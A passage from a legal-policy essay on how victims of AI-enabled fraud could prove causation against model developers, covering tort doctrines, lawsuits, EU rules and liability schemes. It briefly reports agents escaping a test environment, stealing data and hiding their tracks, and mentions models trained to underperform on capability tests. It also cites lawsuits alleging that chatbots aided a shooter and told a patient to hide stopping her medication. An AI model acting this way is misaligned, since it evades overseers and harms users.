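American courts have faced this problem in drug cases. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families to show that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, which corresponds to an attributable fraction above 50%.

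Even a probability above 50% may not be enough to prove causation. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked vehicle at night. The defendant ran the only bus line licensed to use that street, but Massachusetts's highest court held that this did not prove the bus was the defendant's. A pensioner who shows only that most AI-written fraud involves A's model could lose for the same reason.

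Evidence about her own case would help more. If culprits used AI in 200 of the 433 frauds, and 100 of those depended on it, then proving that the fraudster used AI raises the probability that the fraud against her depended on it from 23% to 50%. She still loses, because an even chance is not "more likely than not." She needs more evidence, such as messages showing that the fraudster spoke no English and had never managed a fraud before.

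A closed model's logs might contain such messages, but with open weights there may be no logs. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, because a developer that chooses open weights without good reason is more likely to be found in breach of its duty of care.

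### Is the breach the release or the missing safeguards?

The pensioner also has to show that her loss resulted from the careless part of A's conduct. For example, an unlicensed driver who hits someone despite driving perfectly has broken the law, but the missing license did not cause the crash. What she has to prove therefore depends on what she says A did wrong.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts in negligence cases examine only whether a defendant took enough precautions, so they can't hold a developer liable for deciding to release a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects a developer to do badly with a jury if it defends releasing a model by arguing that the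 danger was impossible to prevent.

Ramakrishnan is probably right that a release can be a breach. But unlike a drug that nobody should take, A's model may help millions of people, and that benefit has to be weighed against its harm. For most models, it should be easier to persuade a jury that the developer left out a reasonable safeguard than that the release itself was a breach.

The breach that is easiest to prove may be the hardest to connect to the pensioner's loss. Suppose the fraud took place in month 2, before B's launch, and could not have happened if A had never released its model. On the illustrative figures used earlier, A would have had a 95% chance of stopping the fraudster by admitting only vetted users, 60% by monitoring a closed model, and 30% by publishing weights with stronger safeguards. A claim that A should have added stronger safeguards to its open weights therefore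 fails, even if A was obviously careless to leave them out.

If the chance that the fraud depended on AI is only 50%, all four claims fail. The claim about vetted users falls to 48%, and even the claim that A should never have released the model reaches only 50%.

A similar difficulty arises if A didn't test its model for misuse. The pensioner would have to show that testing would have revealed the problem and that A would then have fixed it or held the model back. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often relax the standard of proof when it would otherwise shut out a whole category of deserving victims. In cases about missing warnings, for example, many courts presume that people would have followed a warning.

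Courts can also be lenient about proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the recommended maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be sure that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may conclude that the act caused it.

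This reasoning could help a pensioner who knows that the fraudster used A's model and that A skipped its tests, but it would not help her identify the model in the first place. That problem did not arise in *Zuchowicz*, because everyone knew which drug the patient had taken.

### "A rival would have released it" as a defense

Developer A might argue that the pensioner would have lost her savings anyway, because B's model could have written the same email. If the fraud took place in month 2, this is false because B had not launched its model yet. If it took place in month 20, A is correct about counterfactual impact.

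However, courts usually give more weight to what actually happened. If one person shoots a victim, it's no defense that someone else was waiting around the corner with a gun. A court that treated B's model like the second gunman would find that A's model caused the loss, because the fraudster used it. A could then be liable for all 1,800 incidents in which culprits used its model, if victims proved the rest of their claims, even though withholding the model would have prevented only 400. No court appears to have decided this point for an AI model. A's defense is also stronger if the alleged breach is a missing safeguard, because A can argue that the fraudster would simply have switched models.

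A court might instead reduce the damages because of the rival's model. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed a badly placed electric wire on the way down and died from the shock. New Hampshire's highest court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company had deprived him of only a few moments of life, and the damages should reflect that. A might similarly argue that its release brought the pensioner's loss forward by a few months.

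English judges have been less willing to limit a defendant's liability when the later cause of harm was another person's wrong than when it was a disease. In *Baker v. Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons had to amputate. The driver still had to pay for the original disability as if the shooting had never happened. But in *Jobling v. Associated Dairies* (1981), an employer stopped owing compensation for a back injury once the worker developed an unrelated spinal disease.

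If courts applied this distinction to AI, A could not reduce its damages by arguing that the fraudster could have used a careless rival's model instead. A could still make that argument about a careful rival, but that rival's safeguards might well have stopped the fraudster.

The argument is also weak at the breach stage. Rivals' conduct is evidence of what developers normally do, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not carry them. A developer that releases a model without safeguards may therefore be careless even if all its rivals do the same.

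### Doctrines that make causation easier to prove

Courts have sometimes allowed victims to recover damages without proving which of several defendants harmed them. But each doctrine the courts used depended on facts that AI cases may lack.

#### Two hunters

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a companion, and one pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell which gun it came from, so the chance that either hunter had fired it was no better than 50%. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury.

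The rule works best when all the possible culprits were careless and are in court. Suppose the pensioner can prove that the email came from either A's model or B's, and that both companies had skipped basic tests. A court could then require each company to show that its model was not responsible. If B had tested its model properly, she would be less likely to succeed, because only one company would have been careless. Usually she can't even prove that an AI model wrote the email, so the possible culprits include a fraudster working without AI, whom she can't bring to court.

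#### Market share

About 200 companies sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that later caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. By the time the daughters became ill, many could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a portion of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills in question.

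With identical pills, a company that sold 20% of them probably caused about 20% of the harm. AI models differ in what they can do and how well they resist misuse, so a developer's share of users may be very different from its share of frauds:

| Developer | Share of users | Share of frauds committed with these models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

If courts divided liability by share of users, A would pay for less than half of the harm done with its model. B would pay for more harm than was done with its own model, although it may have spent more on safeguards than A. Courts would also have to decide how to count users of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

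New York's highest court faced a similar difficulty in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), where relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers. The court refused to apply market-share liability, partly because guns are not identical and the manufacturers had not all marketed them in the same way. AI developers could make much the same argument.

Market shares also do not help with the 23% problem, because most fraud victims do not know whether AI played any part. The DES daughters knew that their mothers had taken the drug and needed help only to identify its maker.

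#### Asbestos

In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos dust, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust had caused the disease. The United Kingdom's highest court held that a worker needed to show only that an employer had materially increased the risk.

In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover full damages from one employer.

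British courts have accepted proof that a defendant "materially increased the risk" of mesothelioma, which has few causes other than asbestos, but they have refused to relax the rule when the possible causes are very different. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions common in premature babies could also have caused the blindness, so showing that the oxygen had added to the risk was not enough. A model release can materially increase the risk of fraud, but fraud is more like the blindness than mesothelioma, because a victim might have fallen for an email written by a person, a phone call or a cloned website.

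The *Fairchild* rule could still apply where investigators know that AI was involved and several developers were careless. Someone depicted in an AI-made sexual image, for example, might show that it came from one of three carelessly released image models. A judge would then have to decide whether the models were similar enough to treat like the asbestos dust from different employers in *Fairchild*.

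#### Multiple sufficient causes

Courts make an exception to the but-for test when two causes were each enough to produce the same harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and destroyed a man's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railroad could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have destroyed the property.

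This could apply if two attackers, one using A's model and the other B's, disabled the same hospital's computers at the same moment. It is less useful to the pensioner because, as under the NESS test, only the release of the model the fraudster used contributed to the loss of her savings.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. A government usually brings the claim and can ask a court to order the defendant to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up. Public nuisance suits diffuse harm better than negligence does, since a government can rely on the total of 100 extra frauds a month without proving which victims were among the 100.

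State courts disagree about whether public nuisance law applies to products. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger. But Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008, because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly for the same reason.

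If courts require control, the doctrine will reach closed models more easily than open ones, so companies that permanently gave up control would have the better defense. In states that follow California's approach, a court could focus instead on what the developer knew and how it promoted the model. The court could not order the developer to recall the weights, but could order it to help pay for banks' defenses.

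### Current lawsuits against AI developers

Most of the prominent suits so far avoid these problems, because they concern what one named chatbot told one user.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, a student, has pleaded not guilty. State authorities said that ChatGPT had given the shooter information about weapons and about when and where to find the most people. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A survivor filed a separate suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

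OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. This is a claim about marginal risk, with the internet as the baseline. If the shooter could easily have found the same facts with a search engine, ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference.

However, the widow also argues that ChatGPT should have had a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. If the breach is the missing alert, causation depends on whether the police would have stopped the shooter, and it matters much less that the facts were public. In its request to dismiss one of the Florida State suits, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defense, which the widow disputes, according to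 Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI made a similar argument about duty on December 7, 2026, in suits over a February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that a judge had just refused to keep all of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times. Both sides can therefore argue from a detailed record of what the model did, while the pensioner has no such record.

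In a similar suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that before she died, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026)). The case involves one model, one user and a physical injury. The plan could still have made a difference even if a rival's chatbot might also have given her bad advice.

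Lawyers have good reasons to choose such cases. Saved conversations identify the model and may show how it influenced the user. Courts compensate death and injury. The company's relationship with the user makes a duty of care easier to establish, though it helps less when the user attacked a stranger. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot can count as a product, so some victims can claim product liability as well as negligence.

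Eight states filed broader suits against OpenAI in October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe, especially to parents. They give examples of violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice, but a deception claim depends largely on what the company told people, so it may not require proof that a release caused each injury.

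Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, comes closest to a claim for diffuse harm. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and its alleged harms include a loss of critical thinking, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'...*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. A trial on the nuisance claim could test whether a state can rely on the total effect of a chatbot. But the suit concerns one company's own product and does not address what would have happened if OpenAI had held back its product while its rivals released theirs.

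### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

*Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) tested whether a court could make one contributor to a worldwide problem pay in proportion to its share. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake swollen by melting ice. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which had never operated there, for 0.47% of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, or about €17,000. He chose that percentage because researchers had attributed roughly that share of historical industrial emissions to RWE. Later calculations put the share at 0.38%.

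Lliuya relied on a section of the German Civil Code that lets owners demand protection from interference with their property without having to prove carelessness. A regional court dismissed the claim in 2016, but the appeals court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence, and its judges traveled to Peru in 2022.

The Hamm court dismissed the case in May 2025. Its experts put the chance of floodwater reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years at about 1%, and expected little damage if it did. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger. But they accepted that a large emitter could, in principle, have to pay for protection in proportion to its share of emissions.

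That principle would avoid the 50% problem. For instance, a court could order A to pay 9% of the cost of new fraud defenses because 9% of all frauds were AI-caused and involved its model. If the defenses cost $10 million, A would pay $900,000, and nobody would need to show which customers A had harmed.

The case is a difficult model for AI for three reasons. The first is that it requires a serious threat to someone's property. In a country with 10 million adults, 100 extra frauds a month would give each adult about a 0.4% chance of becoming a victim over 30 years. That is less than Lliuya's 1%, although losing one's savings is worse than minor flooding at home. A bank would have a stronger case than any one customer because it is almost certain to face some of the frauds, but its losses are financial and may not count as interference with property.

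Calculating shares is also difficult. Researchers could estimate RWE's emissions from company records, but the 9% figure depends on usage data that rarely exist.

A company's share of emissions also measures how much it contributed, not how much harm would have been avoided without it. RWE would not avoid liability by proving that another power company would have burned the coal, at least if courts calculated its share this way. A would likewise pay for some harm that would have happened without its release.

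### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and replaces rules from 1985. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

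Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the victim has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A broader presumption covers cases that are excessively difficult to prove because of their technical or scientific complexity. The victim then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

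Suppose a criminal uses A's model to write malicious software that deletes a family's photographs. If the family can show that the criminal used A's model and that the model was defective because it lacked basic protections, a court might presume that the defect caused the loss. The criminal's involvement would not by itself reduce A's liability, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party also contributed.

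But the family must connect the malicious software to A's model before these rules help much. A disclosure order is useful only if A has relevant records, and it may not have them if it released the model's weights openly. Courts will also have to decide how probable "likely" is. An attributable fraction of 23% is unlikely to be enough, since it means AI probably did not cause the harm.

#### Open-source software

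The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a modified model will usually be exempt, but a company that sells an app built on that model can be liable for defects in the model.

A company that publishes a model's weights for free is harder to classify. If it charges for the model or collects users' personal data in return, its activity will normally be commercial. If it gives the weights away to weaken a rival or attract customers to its other products, courts will have to decide whether that is commercial. Many open-weight models also come with restrictions that could prevent them from qualifying as open source.

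Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it can become liable as the manufacturer. This makes it easier to hold companies closer to the victim in the supply chain responsible, which helps victims get compensation but does little to establish what effect the original release had.

#### Harms the directive leaves out

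The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data that people use only for work. Only individuals can claim compensation, although their heirs or insurers may be able to take over a claim.

The directive does not impose liability for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. The pensioner would therefore have to rely on national law to recover her savings, as would the other victims in the example if they lost only money. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

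Bad advice from a chatbot is a less certain case because the directive does not treat information as a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the 1985 rules, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. AI developers may argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. Patients can reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, which seems the better argument when a chatbot adapts dangerous advice to a particular person over several weeks.

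## Holding developers accountable without proof that one model caused the harm

A pensioner who sues a developer over a fraud will probably lose if she can't show that AI made a difference to the fraud, let alone which model the fraudster used. A legislature could require less proof by making developers pay even if they were careful, collecting money from the whole industry, or punishing unsafe release procedures whether or not harm follows.

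| Tool | What triggers it | Who pays | Incentive at release | What someone still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm from a model | Its developer | Avoid releases that cost more in damages than they earn | Which model caused the harm |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | An accident that could have been a catastrophe | The model's developer | Reduce risks too large for anyone to pay for | Which model caused the accident, and how likely a catastrophe was |
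| Compulsory insurance | Release, then a successful claim | The developer pays premiums and the insurer pays victims | Add safeguards that lower the premium | How risky the model is, and which model caused the harm |
| Compensation fund | A victim's application | All developers in the scheme | Depends on how the fund divides the bill | Whether AI caused the loss |
| Levy | Use of a model, or its score on a test | Every developer above a threshold | Limit use or dangerous capabilities | How much people use the model, or what it can do |
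| Procedural penalty | Breach of a release procedure | The developer that broke it | Follow the procedure | Whether the developer followed it |

The tools lower in the table need less evidence about individual harms, but they also tie a developer's costs less closely to the harm its own release causes.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. At a hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to adopt this rule for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The pensioner would no longer need A's internal documents to prove carelessness. But she would still have to prove causation, and the chance that AI caused the fraud against her would still be 23%.

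The usual economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the store because it is prettier. Few courts would call that careless, although it endangers more pedestrians. If drivers had to pay for every injury they caused, the truck driver would take the scenic route only if it was worth the added risk. Similarly, strict liability would give A a reason to consider whether an early release is worth the harm it will do.

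That reason is weaker if victims can't trace the harm. Ramakrishnan also notes that strict liability, unlike negligence law, has no check on publishing open weights without good reason.

Strict liability also works badly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The company can choose among three safety programs, and the table shows the expected costs based on those figures.

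| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company can't lose more than its $5 billion, so it chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a company that takes more care may escape liability altogether. On these figures, negligence law could lead the company to adopt the advanced program but not the comprehensive one. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the company would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing more, which is less than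 $60 million. If courts insisted on the comprehensive program, the company would return to the basic one and accept the small chance of bankruptcy.

### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, proposes a way around the bankruptcy problem. A court can't collect $200 billion after a catastrophe, but it can collect a large sum after a smaller accident that revealed the same danger. Weil would add punitive damages in such cases to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have money. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

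punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × loss nobody could pay) / chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, of which the developer and its insurers could pay $10 billion. The expected unpaid loss is $9.9 million. If the same weakness has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million accident, the punitive damages for that accident are $9.9 million divided by 1%, or $990 million. Before the release, the developer therefore faces an expected charge of $9.9 million, equal to the expected loss it would otherwise leave to the public.

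This answers an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that liability alone does little about extreme risks because managers tend to avoid thinking about such enormous losses. Managers would find a 1% chance of owing $990 million harder to ignore.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. If the catastrophe is ten times less likely than the court thinks, the developer pays ten times too much. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is about 50 times the ordinary damages.

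Weil's proposal suits cases where everyone knows whose model was involved. One candidate is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that it involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. The proposal helps much less with the 3,600 frauds, which cause steady losses and have no obvious connection to a larger disaster.

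### Compulsory insurance

A law could require a developer to buy insurance before releasing a model. The developer would then pay for some of the risk at release. If an insurer charged $2 million less for a release limited to vetted users than for one with open weights, the developer would save that money by limiting access, even if nobody ever traced a fraud to its model.

However, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which may be much less than the harm they expect. If victims can rarely prove that A's model was responsible, insuring A will be cheap even if its model makes many frauds possible. Insurance therefore works best alongside a rule that makes claims easier to win. Early premiums would also be guesses, because insurers have little data on large AI losses.

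A government can arrange cover for losses that no single company could pay, as the United States did for nuclear power. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims receive money quickly up to the cap, but the cap doesn't limit the damage itself. An operator also remains liable for harm done by third parties if its security was inadequate, which Kierans and colleagues consider a useful precedent for AI misuse. They suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for federal certification of their safety practices.

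The comparison with nuclear reactors has limits. A reactor has a known owner and location, and a radiation leak leaves physical evidence, whereas an open-weight model has no single location and usually no record of who used it.

### A fund for victims who can't identify the model

In the United Kingdom, a pedestrian injured by a hit-and-run driver can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Every company that sells compulsory motor insurance must belong to the bureau and help fund it. The pedestrian must show that the driver was at fault but doesn't have to identify the driver.

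An AI fund on this model would help someone who can prove that AI was involved but not which developer supplied it, such as a person depicted in an AI-made sexual image. The pensioner is in a worse position than a hit-and-run victim, who at least knows that a car was involved. The bureau restricts property damage claims when nobody can trace the vehicle, which helps prevent false claims. False claims would be a bigger problem for an AI fund, since anyone who lost money to an email could say that AI wrote it.

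The fund could compensate the pensioner only by using statistics to decide payments. It could give each of the 433 monthly fraud victims 23% of their loss, so if she lost $8,000, she would get about $1,850. The fund would pay the equivalent of 100 full losses a month, which is the amount of harm AI caused, and nobody would have to prove anything about a particular email. But the people whose losses really did depend on AI would recover less than a quarter of their money, and most of the fund would go to people who would have lost their money anyway.

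#### Dividing the bill

How the fund charges developers determines whether it gives A a reason to wait. Suppose it has to cover all 3,600 incidents, with each counting as one unit of loss. It could charge in three ways:

- **Equal shares.** Every developer that releases a model during the 36 months pays the same amount. A owes 1,200 units.
- **Usage.** Each developer pays for the incidents in which culprits used its model. A owes 1,800 units.
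- **Date of entry.** Developers whose models are already out split each month's loss equally. A owes 1,567 units, the same as its Shapley value.

The table shows how much A would save by choosing differently. It assumes that culprits use A's and B's models equally between months 4 and 10, and that anyone A turns away switches to a rival as soon as one exists.

| What A does instead | Loss prevented | A saves under equal shares | A saves under usage | A saves under date of entry |
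|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases 2 months later | 200 | 67 | 200 | 200 |
| Releases 6 months later | 400 | 133 | 500 | 500 |
| Releases now with safeguards that stop 30% of misuse | 120 | 40 | 540 | 120 |
| Never releases | 400 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,567 |

Splitting liability equally gives A little reason to delay its release, because A shares the benefit of waiting with B and C. Each month A waits before B launches prevents 100 units of loss but saves A only 33. If each unit is worth $10,000, A would give up at most about $333,000 in profit to wait a month. Charging developers by usage or date of entry raises that limit to $1 million, the full value of the harm A would prevent.

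After month 4, further delay by A prevents nothing because B has already launched, but A still saves 50 units for each month it waits under both usage and date of entry. Both therefore encourage A to wait somewhat too long. For safeguards, A gets credit under date of entry for the 120 incidents they prevent, while under usage it gets credit for 540, including 420 that move to other models.

All three methods reward A too much for never releasing, because A then leaves the scheme and its rivals pay for the loss. Date of entry still seems the best of the three for influencing when A releases. It requires only launch dates, a count of the total loss, and a ruling on which models are equivalent. But it would charge a developer even if nobody misused its model, which makes it harder to defend as a way of dividing blame.

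### Levies on usage or capability

A government could also charge developers before victims apply for compensation. If AI causes $1 million of fraud a month and all models together receive 10 billion requests a month, a levy of a hundredth of a cent per request would cover the loss.

A usage levy charges the same rate for homework help as for a phishing email, so it gives developers little reason to prevent misuse. It also doesn't cover open-weight models run on private computers. A government could charge hosting companies instead, but that would give people another reason to run models privately.

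A levy on capability could depend on a model's score in a hacking test. Open weights are easy to test, and the charge could be higher for them because their developer can't withdraw them. A one-off charge would be the same in month 0 as in month 6, so it would affect whether A releases its model but barely affect when. A monthly charge that falls once rivals offer the same capability would give A a reason to wait while its lead is long. But developers could train a model to do badly on the test, or release one that scores just below the threshold. The tests would therefore need regular updates, and some would have to stay secret.

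### Penalties for breaking release procedures

Most of the law already in force does not require proof that a model caused harm. Regulators can punish a developer for failing to publish a safety plan, follow it or report an incident, even if nobody suffers harm.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
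| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026 | Under the code of practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
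| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | "Immediately," according to the administration's task force | None specified |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. California's baseline is therefore the information people can get without such models, so a developer can't escape its duties by showing that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

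Developers of the most capable models must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, either by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. Reports on serious incidents under the code should describe the chain of events, including the model's outputs. These reports could eventually supply some of the missing evidence about which models contribute to harm, although victims may never see them. California's SB 53, for instance, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

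These laws are only as strict as the procedures they enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

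Fining a company for breaking its own promises can also encourage it to promise less. A regulator can reduce that problem by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, as the EU code does. Fines may also be too small to deter violations. A company with $10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to $300 million in the EU but only $1 million per violation in California. The California fine may be less than the company would earn by launching a week early.

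#### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31, 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what those auditors will check.

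The deadline implements the White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding," according to Roll Call. The task force is stricter about incidents. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that after Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, the task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification but did not specify the consequences. An audit could give A a reason to wait if customers or insurers refuse to deal with a developer that fails one. Otherwise, A can hire an auditor, receive a bad report and release the model anyway.

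### Liability bills in Congress

In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to 葉, the bill would amend federal computer-crime law to make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. People who operate agents could also be liable.

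Hacking laws often require proof of intent, a gap that Ohm described at the hearing and that the bill addresses. The bill does not remove the need to connect a hack to a particular agent. That may be easy when a company's own agents escape from a test, but it would be as hard as ever for an attack using anonymous open weights.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes its requirement that a developer's lack of reasonable care be "a proximate cause" of the harm. Victims would still have to prove causation. The bill would let states keep stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

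*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes September talks on another proposal, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This proposal comes closest to avoiding the problem of proving causation, because the government could act before any harm occurred.

House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The pensioner is a third party, but the draft concerns harm by AI agents and might not cover an email that a fraudster wrote with a chatbot.

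#### Bills that would protect developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' exposure to liability. The RISE Act, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes using their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and the protection would not cover recklessness. S. 5051, a Senate bill on AI agents, would presume that a certified company had complied with the bill's rules unless someone showed otherwise, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

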